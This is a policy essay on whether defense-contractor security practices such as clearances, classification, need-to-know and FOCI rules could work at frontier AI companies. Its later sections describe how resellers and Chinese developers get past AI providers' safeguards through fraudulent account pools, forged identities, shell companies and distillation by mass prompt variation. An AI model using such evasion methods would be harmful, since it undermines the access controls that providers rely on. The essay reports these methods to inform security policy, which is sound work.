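# How frontier AI companies differ from defense contractors, and which defense security practices still work for them

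## How defense contractors are secured, and the argument for treating AI companies the same way

A frontier AI company develops models that match or exceed the most capable available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are current examples. A defense prime contracts directly with a defense ministry for major weapons or systems and manages the subcontractors who make the parts. Both hold technical secrets that foreign governments want. In the United States, primes and their subcontractors must protect their secrets under detailed federal rules, and government inspectors check that they comply. AI companies mostly set their own rules. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that most initiatives to manage AI risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

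Some analysts want to improve security at AI companies by securing them like the firms that build fighter jets and submarines. But AI companies differ from those firms in ways that may make this difficult. They sell to a mass market, run their models in many countries, release new ones every few weeks or months, and publish much of their work. They also sell a continuing service, whereas a prime contractor delivers a product to one government. Some of these differences may make a particular security practice unworkable, while others may be irrelevant to it. Judging which differences matter requires some knowledge of the practices.

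### One contractor, from award to inspection

The main US system is the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), which sets security rules for contractors that hold classified information. The rules are published as part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). Suppose a submarine builder picks a small firm to write sonar software, and the work involves classified information.

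The firm cannot apply for its own facility clearance, which is the government's finding that a company is eligible to hold classified information. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor (here, the submarine builder) must sponsor it, and the request must be based on a real government requirement. The firm must also exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, have a record of lawful conduct, and put cleared people in three posts: a senior manager responsible for the whole facility, a facility security officer, and an official who runs the insider threat program. In a small firm, one person may hold more than one post.

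The government also checks whether a firm is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), meaning that a foreign interest has the power to direct the firm's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm the contract. The firm discloses its foreign ties on a standard form, and the remedy depends on how strong they are. If a foreign shareholder's stake is too small to elect a director, a board resolution that shuts the shareholder out of classified matters may be enough. If a foreign owner has a board seat but not control, the firm needs an agreement that puts at least one cleared US citizen on the board as an outside director. An owner who effectively controls the firm can keep minority representation on the board under a stricter agreement, but access to Top Secret and similarly guarded material then usually requires a separate finding that it is consistent with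 national security. Alternatively, the owner can transfer the voting rights to cleared US citizens approved by the government and keep only the financial benefit. FOCI also covers ties other than ownership. The remedies for those include reducing foreign-source income, which is a small demand on a firm whose only major customer is the US government.

The government then investigates each employee who needs access and decides whether to grant a personnel clearance. The firm may request only as many clearances as the work requires and may not clear extra staff for later. Non-citizens are almost entirely excluded. The government can give a non-citizen a limited authorization if the person has rare skills that a contract urgently needs and no American who could be cleared is readily available. This authorization never extends to Top Secret.

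A clearance alone does not give an employee access to classified information. The employee must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, meaning that whoever holds the information has determined that the employee requires it for a task essential to the contract. For example, a cleared engineer who works on a submarine's galley is not entitled to see its sonar code.

A contractor eligible to hold secrets still needs government approval for how it stores them, whether in certified safes, vaults built to a federal standard, or specially constructed rooms. A government official must also authorize the computers that will process classified data. By default, contractors must number each copy of a Top Secret item, get a receipt when it moves, inventory it every year, and use two people to destroy it. Sending classified material abroad, even to a US government office, requires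 either written authorization or a classified contract that provides for it.

From then on, the firm must report signs of espionage or sabotage to the FBI. It must also tell its overseeing agency, which for most defense work is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, about adverse information on cleared employees, suspicious approaches to them, changes in ownership, and any loss or suspected compromise of classified material. If hackers get into a classified system, the firm must report it immediately and include a sample of the malicious software if it has isolated one.

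The same agency inspects firms, with a frequency that depends on risk. It normally gives notice but may arrive without any, and its reviewers can examine employees, rooms and containers. The firm also inspects itself at least once a year, and its senior manager certifies in writing that it has done so and fixed any problems it found. A firm that cannot or will not comply can lose its clearance, and must then return or dispose of all the classified material it holds. As a lesser penalty, the agency can invalidate the clearance, which bars the firm from new classified contracts. Either penalty threatens the survival of a company that depends on defense work, which is probably much of the reason firms comply.

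All of these duties attach to classified information, which a company cannot create by itself. Only a government official can make the initial decision to classify something, and only if the government owns it, produced it, had it produced or controls it. Material that a contractor originates outside a classified contract must also incorporate classified information to which the contractor already had access. Sonar software that the Navy paid for easily meets these conditions, but a model that a company trains with its own money, on unclassified data, for its own customers does not. The exception is nuclear data, which the Department of Energy may classify even when a private party generated them.

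### Unclassified information and exports

Unclassified technical information can reveal a good deal about a weapon such as a submarine. The Pentagon protects sensitive information of this kind through a contract clause, 252.204-7012, in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds to the general procurement rules. *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) requires contractors to meet NIST SP 800-171, a cybersecurity standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Contractors must report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovery, preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, and give the Pentagon access for forensic work on request. They must also include the same terms in any subcontract that involves the protected information, so the duties apply to suppliers at every level who handle it.

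The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether contractors meet the standard. According to SecurityWeek, Level 2 covers the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, and either the contractor or an outside assessor checks compliance. Level 3 adds 24 requirements to protect against advanced persistent threats, the long intrusions typical of state hackers. Government assessors check Level 3 compliance every three years.

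A second phase, with compulsory outside assessments, was due to start in November 2026. In July the War Department (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended it because of the cost to small firms. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, added that there were too few assessors to do the work by the deadline. The duties under the DFARS clause remain. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department is checking them for now through self-assessments and government-led evaluations, and that Davies thinks the program should rely less on assessments at a single point in time. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term fixes by late October. Defense security, as a model for AI companies, includes this program and its shortage of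 assessors.

Separate rules govern exports. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover items on the US Munitions List and their technical data, such as blueprints, instructions and directly related software. ITAR also covers defense services, which include helping a foreign person design or repair a listed item, even in the United States. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export, so even a conversation can require a license. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers against a frontier AI company.

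### What an AI company has to protect

An AI company's most obvious secret is its model weights, the numbers a model learned in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. In one respect, this makes stealing weights worse than stealing a weapon design, because a spy with submarine blueprints still needs a shipyard. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared the theft of weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos.

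Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better, and people can carry them in their heads. In 2024 Aschenbrenner considered them the more urgent problem, estimating that stealing them would help China as much as making its computing cluster ten or more times larger. He extrapolated this figure from a trend in which better methods cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year, not from any actual theft. Thousands of people across the industry had access to the most important secrets at the time, but he guessed that only dozens at a given lab needed the key details of a given breakthrough.

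A company needs to protect the weights of models it has trained but not released as carefully as any others. It also needs to protect knowledge of what these models can do, which a rival could use to plan its own research. The company's staff may be working with these models every day. Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, because the thief could immediately use it to develop a successor.

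RAND, a research organization, grades the protection of model weights on a scale of five Security Levels, based on which attackers the defenses can stop. SL1 defenses can stop amateurs, and SL5 defenses can stop the top operations of the most capable states. A draft standard for SL5 now exists. Google DeepMind published a similar scale from 0 to 4. According to Aschenbrenner, the company admitted in 2024 that it was at level 0, while stopping a state like North Korea would have required level 3.

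Such scales measure an outcome, whereas the NISP rules mostly prescribe conduct. If a company followed every rule, a state that tries hard enough could still steal its weights.

### The argument by analogy

Stripped down, the case for defense-style security at AI companies goes like this:

1. AI companies hold secrets that states want as much as they want weapons designs.
2. The defense system protects such secrets from states.
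3. So the government should apply the defense system to AI companies.

The strongest short statement of this argument is still Aschenbrenner's from 2024. He wrote that within a few years AI secrets would clearly matter more to the country's defense than any others, "deserving treatment on par with B-21 bomber or Columbia-class submarine blueprints". His proposed measures go beyond the NISP. Data centers used for training or inference (running a trained model to answer requests) would have an air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside. Researchers would need clearances and would work under constant monitoring in rooms built for classified intelligence. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the National Security Agency or a similar body would test the defenses by continually trying to break in.

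A year later, in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argued in the magazine War on the Rocks for securing AI companies like defense contractors. AI labs, he wrote, "are treated as commercial ventures when they are already operating as strategic sites". Under his plan, low-risk models would stay unregulated, while the riskiest would require staff with security clearances, data centers audited by the government, and a new classification system that would make both the models and the methods for making them state secrets. A new system would be needed because the present one cannot cover privately trained models.

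There is real evidence that states want these secrets, though it is weaker than the rhetoric suggests. Both writers cite a Chinese national whom US prosecutors charged with stealing AI technology from Google. Arnold adds a former FBI director's statement that the bureau opened a new China-related counterintelligence case every 12 hours, but that figure covers far more than AI. He also cites a 2025 report by the firm Gladstone AI on attacks that could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000, which would be sabotage rather than theft. None of this shows that any intelligence service ranks AI secrets with bomber designs. Even if they rank lower, ordinary commercial security is probably too weak against states that want them badly enough to commit their intelligence services.

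The claim that the defense system keeps states out is shakier. Aschenbrenner himself notes that states have broken into an atomic weapons program behind an air gap and stolen 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. He acknowledges that the government's record is imperfect, but argues that only the government can vet employees intensively, threaten prison for leaks and draw on long experience of how states attack. He cites one unnamed expert's estimate that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the model weights if it made them its first priority. He thinks private methods might be enough against ordinary economic espionage, and points to trading firms that protect secrets someone could reveal in an hour's conversation.

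He also argues that security is worth having even if it slows research. If it slowed American research by a tenth, the country would still keep nine tenths of its progress as a lead, whereas stolen research gives no lead. This argument holds only if the measures stop the theft and slow research by about a tenth, and both depend on how well the measures fit the company using them.

Someone must also have the power to impose security rules on AI companies. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US security compliance regimes, from nuclear plants to health care, and sketched what each type might look like for AI. Rules tied to federal procurement, as the defense rules largely are, would apply only to developers who choose to do business with the government. Congress would have to pass a law to bind every high-risk developer, and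 the researchers expect that approach to burden the industry most.

A more basic objection is that AI is too unlike weapons for the comparison to hold. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, makes this objection to the popular analogy with nuclear arms. She grants that the analogy rightly draws attention to how much power single individuals hold, but argues that the harm from AI comes when people misuse models that companies have released to them. She quotes two experts who find in the nuclear world "no comparable analog to the public release" of a general capability that its users can go on improving. Her objection also applies to Arnold's comparison of AI labs to private nuclear facilities. The argument for treating AI companies like defense contractors therefore needs a further premise, that what protects a submarine design in a shipyard would also protect model weights in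 a company that offers its product to the public. The objection does not show that vaults or clearances would fail at an AI company, since Gibbons is writing about control and misuse more than theft.

### Which differences matter

Many of the differences between AI companies and prime defense contractors don't affect whether defense security practices would work at AI companies. A difference matters only if a practice depends on a condition that AI companies lack.

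AI companies can use need-to-know and annual self-inspections even though they make software rather than ships, and the defense rules already cover software. An employee of a chatbot company can report a suspicious approach from a stranger as easily as a sonar engineer can. Classification is different because it depends on the government owning or controlling the information, and a privately trained model does not meet that condition.

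For the main defense practices the conditions look roughly like this:

| Practice | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Facility clearance | A government body or cleared contractor that needs the company to handle classified information |
| FOCI remedies | Foreign ties few enough to cut or wall off |
| Personnel clearances | Enough qualified US citizens, and time to investigate them |
| Need-to-know | Work that splits into tasks, so that few people need the whole |
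| Approved storage | A secret that stays in a small number of known places |
| Incident reporting | A company able to notice the incident and an agency ready to act on the report |
| Security reviews | Operations that change slowly enough for a review to stay accurate |

A company that doesn't meet one of these conditions today could meet it later. The Atomic Energy Act lets the Energy Department classify nuclear data that it neither owns nor paid for, and Congress could in principle pass a similar law for model weights. Other conditions would take more than a new law to meet. For example, an AI company could reduce its foreign income to the level of a sonar subcontractor's only by turning away most of its foreign customers.

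## One government buyer or a commercial market

For a typical prime defense contractor, the US government is the main customer, owns or controls the most sensitive information, and pays much of the cost of guarding it. These conditions usually hold together, but they have different effects. Being the main customer gives the government leverage over the firm. Owning or controlling the information gives the government the legal power to classify it. Paying for security removes the firm's main reason to skimp on it. An AI company could meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

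### Who buys

Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 fighter, is the largest American prime contractor. Lockheed Martin (2026) reported sales of $75.0 billion for 2025. According to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with regulators, 72% of those sales (about $54 billion) went to the US government, including 63% (about $47 billion) to the War Department. Many of its foreign customers buy through a US government program, so the US government is involved in those sales too. Boeing, which also sells airliners, depends less on the government.

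Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Their Pentagon contracts are tiny by comparison. Anthropic signed one worth $200 million in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and OpenAI received one of the same size a month earlier. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $200 million in about 26 hours, and OpenAI does so in less than two days. Lockheed receives that much from the War Department roughly every day and a half.

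The government buys somewhat more AI than these contracts show, because agencies also buy it through cloud companies and other contractors, but not enough to close the gap. If Anthropic kept all its present revenue, the government would have to spend about $175 billion a year on top of that to make up 72% of the total, as it does at Lockheed. That is nearly four times what the War Department pays Lockheed.

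The government's share of a company's revenue matters because the government enforces defense rules by threatening to withhold work. That share also affects who sets the contract terms. Lockheed sometimes starts work before it and the government have agreed on a price and specifications. If they never agree, the government can impose the terms, and Lockheed must do the work on those terms unless it wins an appeal.

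Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a rough test of what happens when a supplier has other customers. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that it would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. When talks failed in early 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, canceled its contracts and began removing Claude from its systems. Losing the Pentagon as a customer would threaten a prime contractor's survival, but Anthropic did not give in. Fortune's growth figures imply that its revenue was about 3.6 times as high in the third quarter as in the first, when the Pentagon cut it off.

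A California court suspended part of the government's action within weeks, so the episode was not a clean test. The government also had more leverage than its purchases suggest. Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars, many times the value of the contract, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The designation also restricts defense contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work, and it can frighten customers with no military ties. The company warned investors that, however the litigation ends, buyers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra contractual protections, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

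The government can badly hurt an AI company by excluding it, but exclusion is a poor tool for supervising how the company stores its model weights or vets its engineers. An agency can credibly threaten to exclude a supplier over a major dispute, but hardly over each late inspection report. Mitch and colleagues expect a related weakness in any security regime that works through federal purchasing: AI developers may decline to take part if the requirements are too strict, so the government may have to keep them mild.

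### Whose secret it is

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, sets the conditions for classifying information. An official with classification authority must judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also fall into one of several listed categories. One, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, could easily cover a frontier model. Finally, the information must belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it.

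A commercial model such as Claude fails only the last condition, and the Pentagon does not change that by becoming a customer.

Information that a company owns can still be eligible for classification if the company produced it for the government. Stealth technology that Lockheed develops under an Air Force contract, for example, is eligible no matter who holds the patent. Lockheed owns many patents and trade secrets, including some that came out of government work. The government gets certain rights in what a contractor develops under government contracts or with government money, and can even let the contractor's competitors use it, but the company can keep legal title.

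It would also be hard to get around the rule by claiming "control" of a company's weights. The order defines control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information, and a company's weights did not originate in an agency. If Congress required AI companies to get a license before each release, the licensing agency would have power over the company, but it still wouldn't have originated the weights.

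Some information about an AI model can meet the condition. If the National Security Agency tests a commercial model and finds a way to make it reveal its users' data, the agency can classify that finding, because it produced it, while the model stays on sale. If the Pentagon pays a company to train a special version of its model on classified intelligence reports, the new weights would probably qualify too, since the company made them for the government out of classified material. But almost all of the special version's ability would come from the commercial model it was built on. Classification would protect what the government added, but a spy could still get most of the value by stealing the commercial model's weights.

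Other laws can reach technology that private parties made for themselves, though none works like classification.

Export controls apply regardless of who paid for a technology. Because they also cover releases to foreign nationals, they give a company a strong reason to know who has access to its weights. But they mostly regulate transfers, so they don't amount to a full security program with vaults, guards and inspections. The ordinary rules for civilian technology also exempt most information that its owner has published.

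**Invention secrecy orders** in their present form date from a 1951 law. When someone applies for a patent, the Patent Office can show the application to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. This applies even if the inventor never took government money, and the inventor can claim compensation. Orders last up to a year, and the government can renew them. Because the process starts with a patent application, it doesn't cover training methods that a company keeps as trade secrets, or model weights, which nobody patents.

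**The Atomic Energy Act** goes furthest. It covers data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing nuclear material such as enriched uranium, and on using that material to produce energy. These data are restricted from the moment they exist, without an official having to classify them, and stay restricted unless the government declassifies them. If a commercial model worked out details of a bomb design, the Act could plausibly apply to that output. It would not cover the model's skill at writing software or finding security flaws, which is probably what most thieves would want.

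A similar law for model weights would have to specify how companies could keep selling access to something that was legally a secret. The Act does not face this problem because nuclear weapon designs have few legitimate private buyers, whereas frontier models are the main product of companies with tens of billions of dollars in annual sales.

### Who pays for the guards

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general procurement rules, contractors can charge the government for "allowable" costs, which are those that are reasonable, related to the contract and not specifically excluded. Allowable costs explicitly include the wages and equipment of guards, the depreciation of protective installations, and the necessary expense of meeting military requirements. The government also pays directly for the background investigations for contractors' security clearances.

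A defense contractor's plant might spend $10 million a year on guards, vaults and network monitoring. Its accountants count this as overhead and divide it among the plant's contracts, perhaps in proportion to the labor each one uses. A contract with 40% of the labor would then carry $4 million. If the government has agreed to reimburse the contractor's costs, it pays the $4 million. If the contract has a fixed price, the two sides usually factor in the expected $4 million when they negotiate that price, and the contractor pays for any overrun.

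This changes how a firm sees a new rule. Lockheed tells its investors that it does not expect environmental compliance to hurt it much, mainly because it can include nearly all of those costs in its prices to the government. Security costs work the same way, although some costs of secrecy stay with the contractor. For instance, Lockheed cannot insure government property on certain classified contracts because it is not allowed to tell the insurer enough about the work.

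An AI company has no comparable arrangement. OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon agreement was for a fixed amount, and the company's other customers pay market prices, which do not rise automatically when it spends more on security. Even if the Pentagon agreed to reimburse costs, it would owe only the share attributable to its own work. If an AI company with Anthropic's revenue spent $1 billion a year on security, sold the Pentagon $200 million of services, and allocated the cost in proportion to revenue, the Pentagon's share would be about $3 million. The government could pay for a separate classified facility in full, but that would protect only the work done inside it.

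Frontier AI companies may be able to afford the other $997 million. The harder question is whether spending it is in their interest. When a foreign state steals a model, the company loses some business, but much of the harm may fall on everyone else. Let a security measure cost *C* and lower the probability of theft by *p*. Theft would cost the company *L* and everyone else *E*. A company that considers only its own interests will buy the measure when

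*pL* > *C*

whereas the public as a whole gains from it when

*p*(*L* + *E*) > *C*.

Suppose the measure costs $300 million and lowers the chance of theft by five percentage points, and a theft would cost the company $4 billion and others $20 billion. The measure is worth $1.2 billion to society but only $200 million to the company, so the company will not buy it. The numbers are invented, but this gap between the value to society and the value to the company exists whenever *E*, the cost to others, is large. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

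Mitch and colleagues found that security regimes exist for different reasons. The rules for nuclear reactors and chemical plants address a market failure. A breach could harm the public more than the owner, so the owner may invest too little in security. The NISP instead protects the government's own data when a contractor needs to use them. The government bears the loss if a submarine design leaks, so it has a strong reason to require good protection and pay for it.

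The defense system can be strict partly because the government, which wants the security, also pays for it. This is a serious problem for the argument by analogy. If the government copied the rules without the payment, AI companies would have a constant incentive to do the minimum. They might still comply, as nuclear plant operators do, but the government would have to rely on inspections and penalties instead of the reimbursement it gives prime contractors. That kind of regime also needs continuing support from Congress. Congress let the legal authority for the chemical plant rules lapse in 2023, and the government can no longer enforce them.

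Mitch and colleagues rate a mandatory regime for high-risk AI developers as the most secure of their four options, but they had too little public data to determine which existing regimes produce the best security. They also suggest ways the government could help without buying anything, such as giving AI companies more access to its personnel vetting programs and to its teams that test defenses by attacking them. Such help would lower *C* for the company, which could make a measure worth adopting without a contract or a new mandate.

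### A delivered article or a continuing service

When a shipyard delivers a submarine, the Navy takes possession of it. The builder may keep repairing it, but can't block the Navy from using it on a mission. An AI company's customer usually receives only answers, while the model stays on computers that the company or its cloud provider runs. The company can replace the model with a new version, change which requests it refuses, or close the customer's account.

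The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic made this difference a legal question. The government acted under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and the cases went to different courts. In September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld one designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

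The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued in support of the government that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology can endanger operations even if the vendor does not want to sabotage them. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer replied that the government can just not buy a model that does not meet its needs.

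That answer is good before the military adopts a model but weaker afterward. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it. Anthropic called this a contradiction, and the requirement does seem at odds with the claim that Claude was dangerous. The requirement also suggests that the Pentagon had come to depend on Claude and could not stop using it immediately.

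The ruling is limited evidence about the size of the risk, because the majority did not need to find that Anthropic was likely to disrupt an operation. It held that weighing the dangers of a new technology was the Secretary's job and that he had stayed within his authority. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California had called the record behind the government's actions "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and struck down the parallel designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views.

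The majority's phrase also covers two problems that need different remedies. The first is that the company might switch off access or change the model. The Pentagon could largely prevent this by running its own copy of the weights on a network the company cannot reach. The second is that the company may have trained the model to refuse certain tasks. Those refusals are part of the weights, so the Pentagon's copy would have them too. To remove them, the Pentagon would need the company's cooperation or the right and skill to retrain the model itself.

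The F-35 fits the contrast poorly because its buyers still depend heavily on the seller after delivery. Lockheed has continuing contracts to modernize the aircraft and provide logistics and training. The Government Accountability Office (2023), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *F-35 Aircraft* that the US military relied heavily on contractors for maintenance and lacked technical data it needed to do more of the work itself. Software matters so much that in 2023 the Pentagon stopped accepting new jets with an unfinished upgrade and did not resume for about a year.

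So a buyer can own an article and still depend on its maker. But an F-35 that loses contractor support can normally still fly the next day and becomes less useful over weeks or months, as parts run out and software ages. A hosted model can stop working at once. Who can refuse the buyer also differs. Lockheed doesn't reserve a right to decide which lawful missions the Air Force may fly, and it would risk most of its income if it tried. For foreign buyers, the bigger worry is the U.S. government, which controls exports of parts and software. Anthropic did claim a say in how its models are used, and it had enough other customers to hold out. More money might not have changed its position either, because according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

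A continuing service helps protect against theft because the customer never holds the weights and so can't lose them. The seller can also cut off a customer who turns out to be hostile, which the maker of a delivered weapon can't do. Iran, for example, bought F-14 fighters from the United States before its 1979 revolution and kept flying them for decades afterward. The disadvantage of a service is that the weights must be loaded on working computers whenever customers are using the model, so the seller can never lock them away.

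The usual defense security practices do little about the risk that the appeals court accepted. The NISP guards against leaks and foreign influence, but it doesn't stop an American company with cleared staff and secure vaults from changing its own product. Contract terms are a more obvious remedy. The Pentagon could require advance notice of changes, a fixed version it has tested, and a copy it may run if the seller withdraws. It would have to negotiate for these terms, though, and the company can afford to refuse them.

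## Customers nobody has cleared

About 20 countries have bought or ordered the F-35. Tens of thousands of people fly or maintain it, and nearly all of them work for armed forces or contractors that have vetted them. OpenAI has vetted almost none of the people who use its chatbot, ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that cites Bloomberg.

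The count is rough because a person with several accounts or devices can appear in it more than once, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed 900 million weekly users in February and more than a billion active users by the end of July. By these figures, ChatGPT has been gaining about a million users a day, so in less than a week it gains as many users as there are people cleared for access to US classified information, roughly four million.

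Business customers are fewer but still numerous. OpenAI reported more than nine million paying business users in February. Anthropic has 11,900 customers above $100,000, according to its prospectus, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). A company could plausibly investigate 11,900 customers one at a time, but not everyone who works for them. Rijo also reports that Anthropic's enterprise users who don't write code bring in less than $75 a month on average. A background investigation for a Top Secret clearance costs several thousand dollars, which is years of revenue from one such user.

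OpenAI and Anthropic each sell in well over a hundred countries. A prime contractor also sells abroad, but to a short list of buyers, and the US government approves each one.

### What the company sees

A student who opens a Claude account on Anthropic's website gives an email address, usually a phone number, and a payment card if she wants a paid plan. Her IP address suggests which country she is in. None of this proves her name, employer or nationality.

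A travel agency that builds a booking assistant connects its software to Claude through the programming interface (API). Anthropic issues the agency a key, a secret code that the software sends with each request so that Anthropic knows which account to bill. Anthropic can see the text of the requests, when they arrive and which internet addresses they come from, but it cannot independently verify who is typing into the booking assistant.

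A bank might instead buy Claude through a cloud company. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, lists Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as sellers. The cloud company opens the account and sends the bill, so Anthropic relies on that company for much of its information about the bank. Aggregators, which offer many developers' models through one connection, put another company between the developer and the user. Some automatically obscure data about the user, according to a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI on the copying of American models by Chinese companies.

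Sometimes even the user doesn't know which model is answering. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, secretly passed some requests meant for its own Kimi models to Claude and showed its customers Claude's answers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. Anthropic thinks one of these customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. This customer uploaded data on one person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic received the request, but the account that sent it probably appeared to be in a different country from the customer.

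So an AI company can know a lot about what a customer does with its model but very little about who the customer is.

### Substitutes for need-to-know

Need-to-know works in a shipyard because whoever holds the sonar code can find out what job an engineer is doing and whether it requires the code. An AI company's customers set their own tasks and rarely explain them. The company also can't release only the part of the model that a task requires, because the same weights are used to write wedding speeches and to find security flaws. It can choose which requests to answer, but a request often doesn't reveal its purpose, since an engineer testing his employer's network may type the same words as a criminal breaking into it.

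AI companies therefore rely on cruder screens, such as refusing whole countries and their companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the company does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic does not support Russia or Iran either. The ban on subsidiaries resembles the FOCI rules, but the government checks a defense contractor's foreign ties, whereas most AI customers only have to accept the terms of service. Anthropic's contract for schools, for example, requires them to comply with its list of supported regions and to cooperate if Anthropic asks to verify who they are and how they use the service. According to Anthropic, MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used a shell company with no obvious link to itself to set up a reseller of American models.

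Companies also check some customers' identities. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale or traffic from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. A gray market helps customers evade these checks. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes sellers who register accounts in bulk, supply foreign phone numbers and forge identity documents. If forgery fails, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to pass the check in person. According to a profile of this market in the newsletter ChinaTalk, each new control, from location blocking to live face checks, had led to a matching form of evasion.

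Uren reports that buyers in China pay as much as 70 to 90 percent less than the official price for American AI. If the checks worked well, they would pay more than buyers elsewhere. The resellers harvest free sign-up credits, split one subscription among many people, and sell logs of their customers' conversations to AI developers. Some charge for a frontier model and supply a cheaper one. Much of the demand comes from students, hobbyists and programmers with no interest in espionage. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, engineers at several Chinese technology companies said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code.

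Monitoring works better because it doesn't depend on what customers say about themselves. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt instructing Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. One such request is innocent, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same skill, suggest that someone is copying the model. Anthropic looks for these patterns with classifiers, programs trained to flag suspicious requests, and links accounts through shared payment methods and timing. But the copiers adapt. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that served the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

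Special access for vetted users is the nearest thing to a clearance. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organizations access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, so they can find and fix flaws in their own systems. The general public gets Fable, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards against use for hacking. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives vetted security researchers and companies access that ordinary customers don't have. These programs partly restore need-to-know, since the user has declared a job and the company has judged that the job calls for the stronger tool.

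*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access but criticizes how companies set the tiers. Each company makes its own rules, without shared criteria or a clear way to challenge a refusal, and some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have received. The government's rules for personnel clearances are public, and someone who is turned down can appeal. AI companies could adopt public rules and appeals without copying the rest of the clearance system.

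### Compared with selling arms abroad

Prime contractors' foreign sales are a fairer comparison than their sales to the Pentagon, because foreign users, like AI users, are outside the seller's control. In a foreign military sale, the US government sells the weapon to another government. The buyer promises to use it only for agreed purposes, to guard it about as well as the United States would, and not to transfer it without American consent.

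After delivery, US officials in the buyer's country check whether the buyer is keeping these promises. For most equipment, the checks are routine and fairly light. For sensitive items such as Stinger missiles and some night-vision devices, officials inspect storage sites and compare serial numbers with their records, normally every year. War makes these inspections difficult. In January 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that more than half of the closely tracked equipment sent to Ukraine, measured by value, was overdue for inventory.

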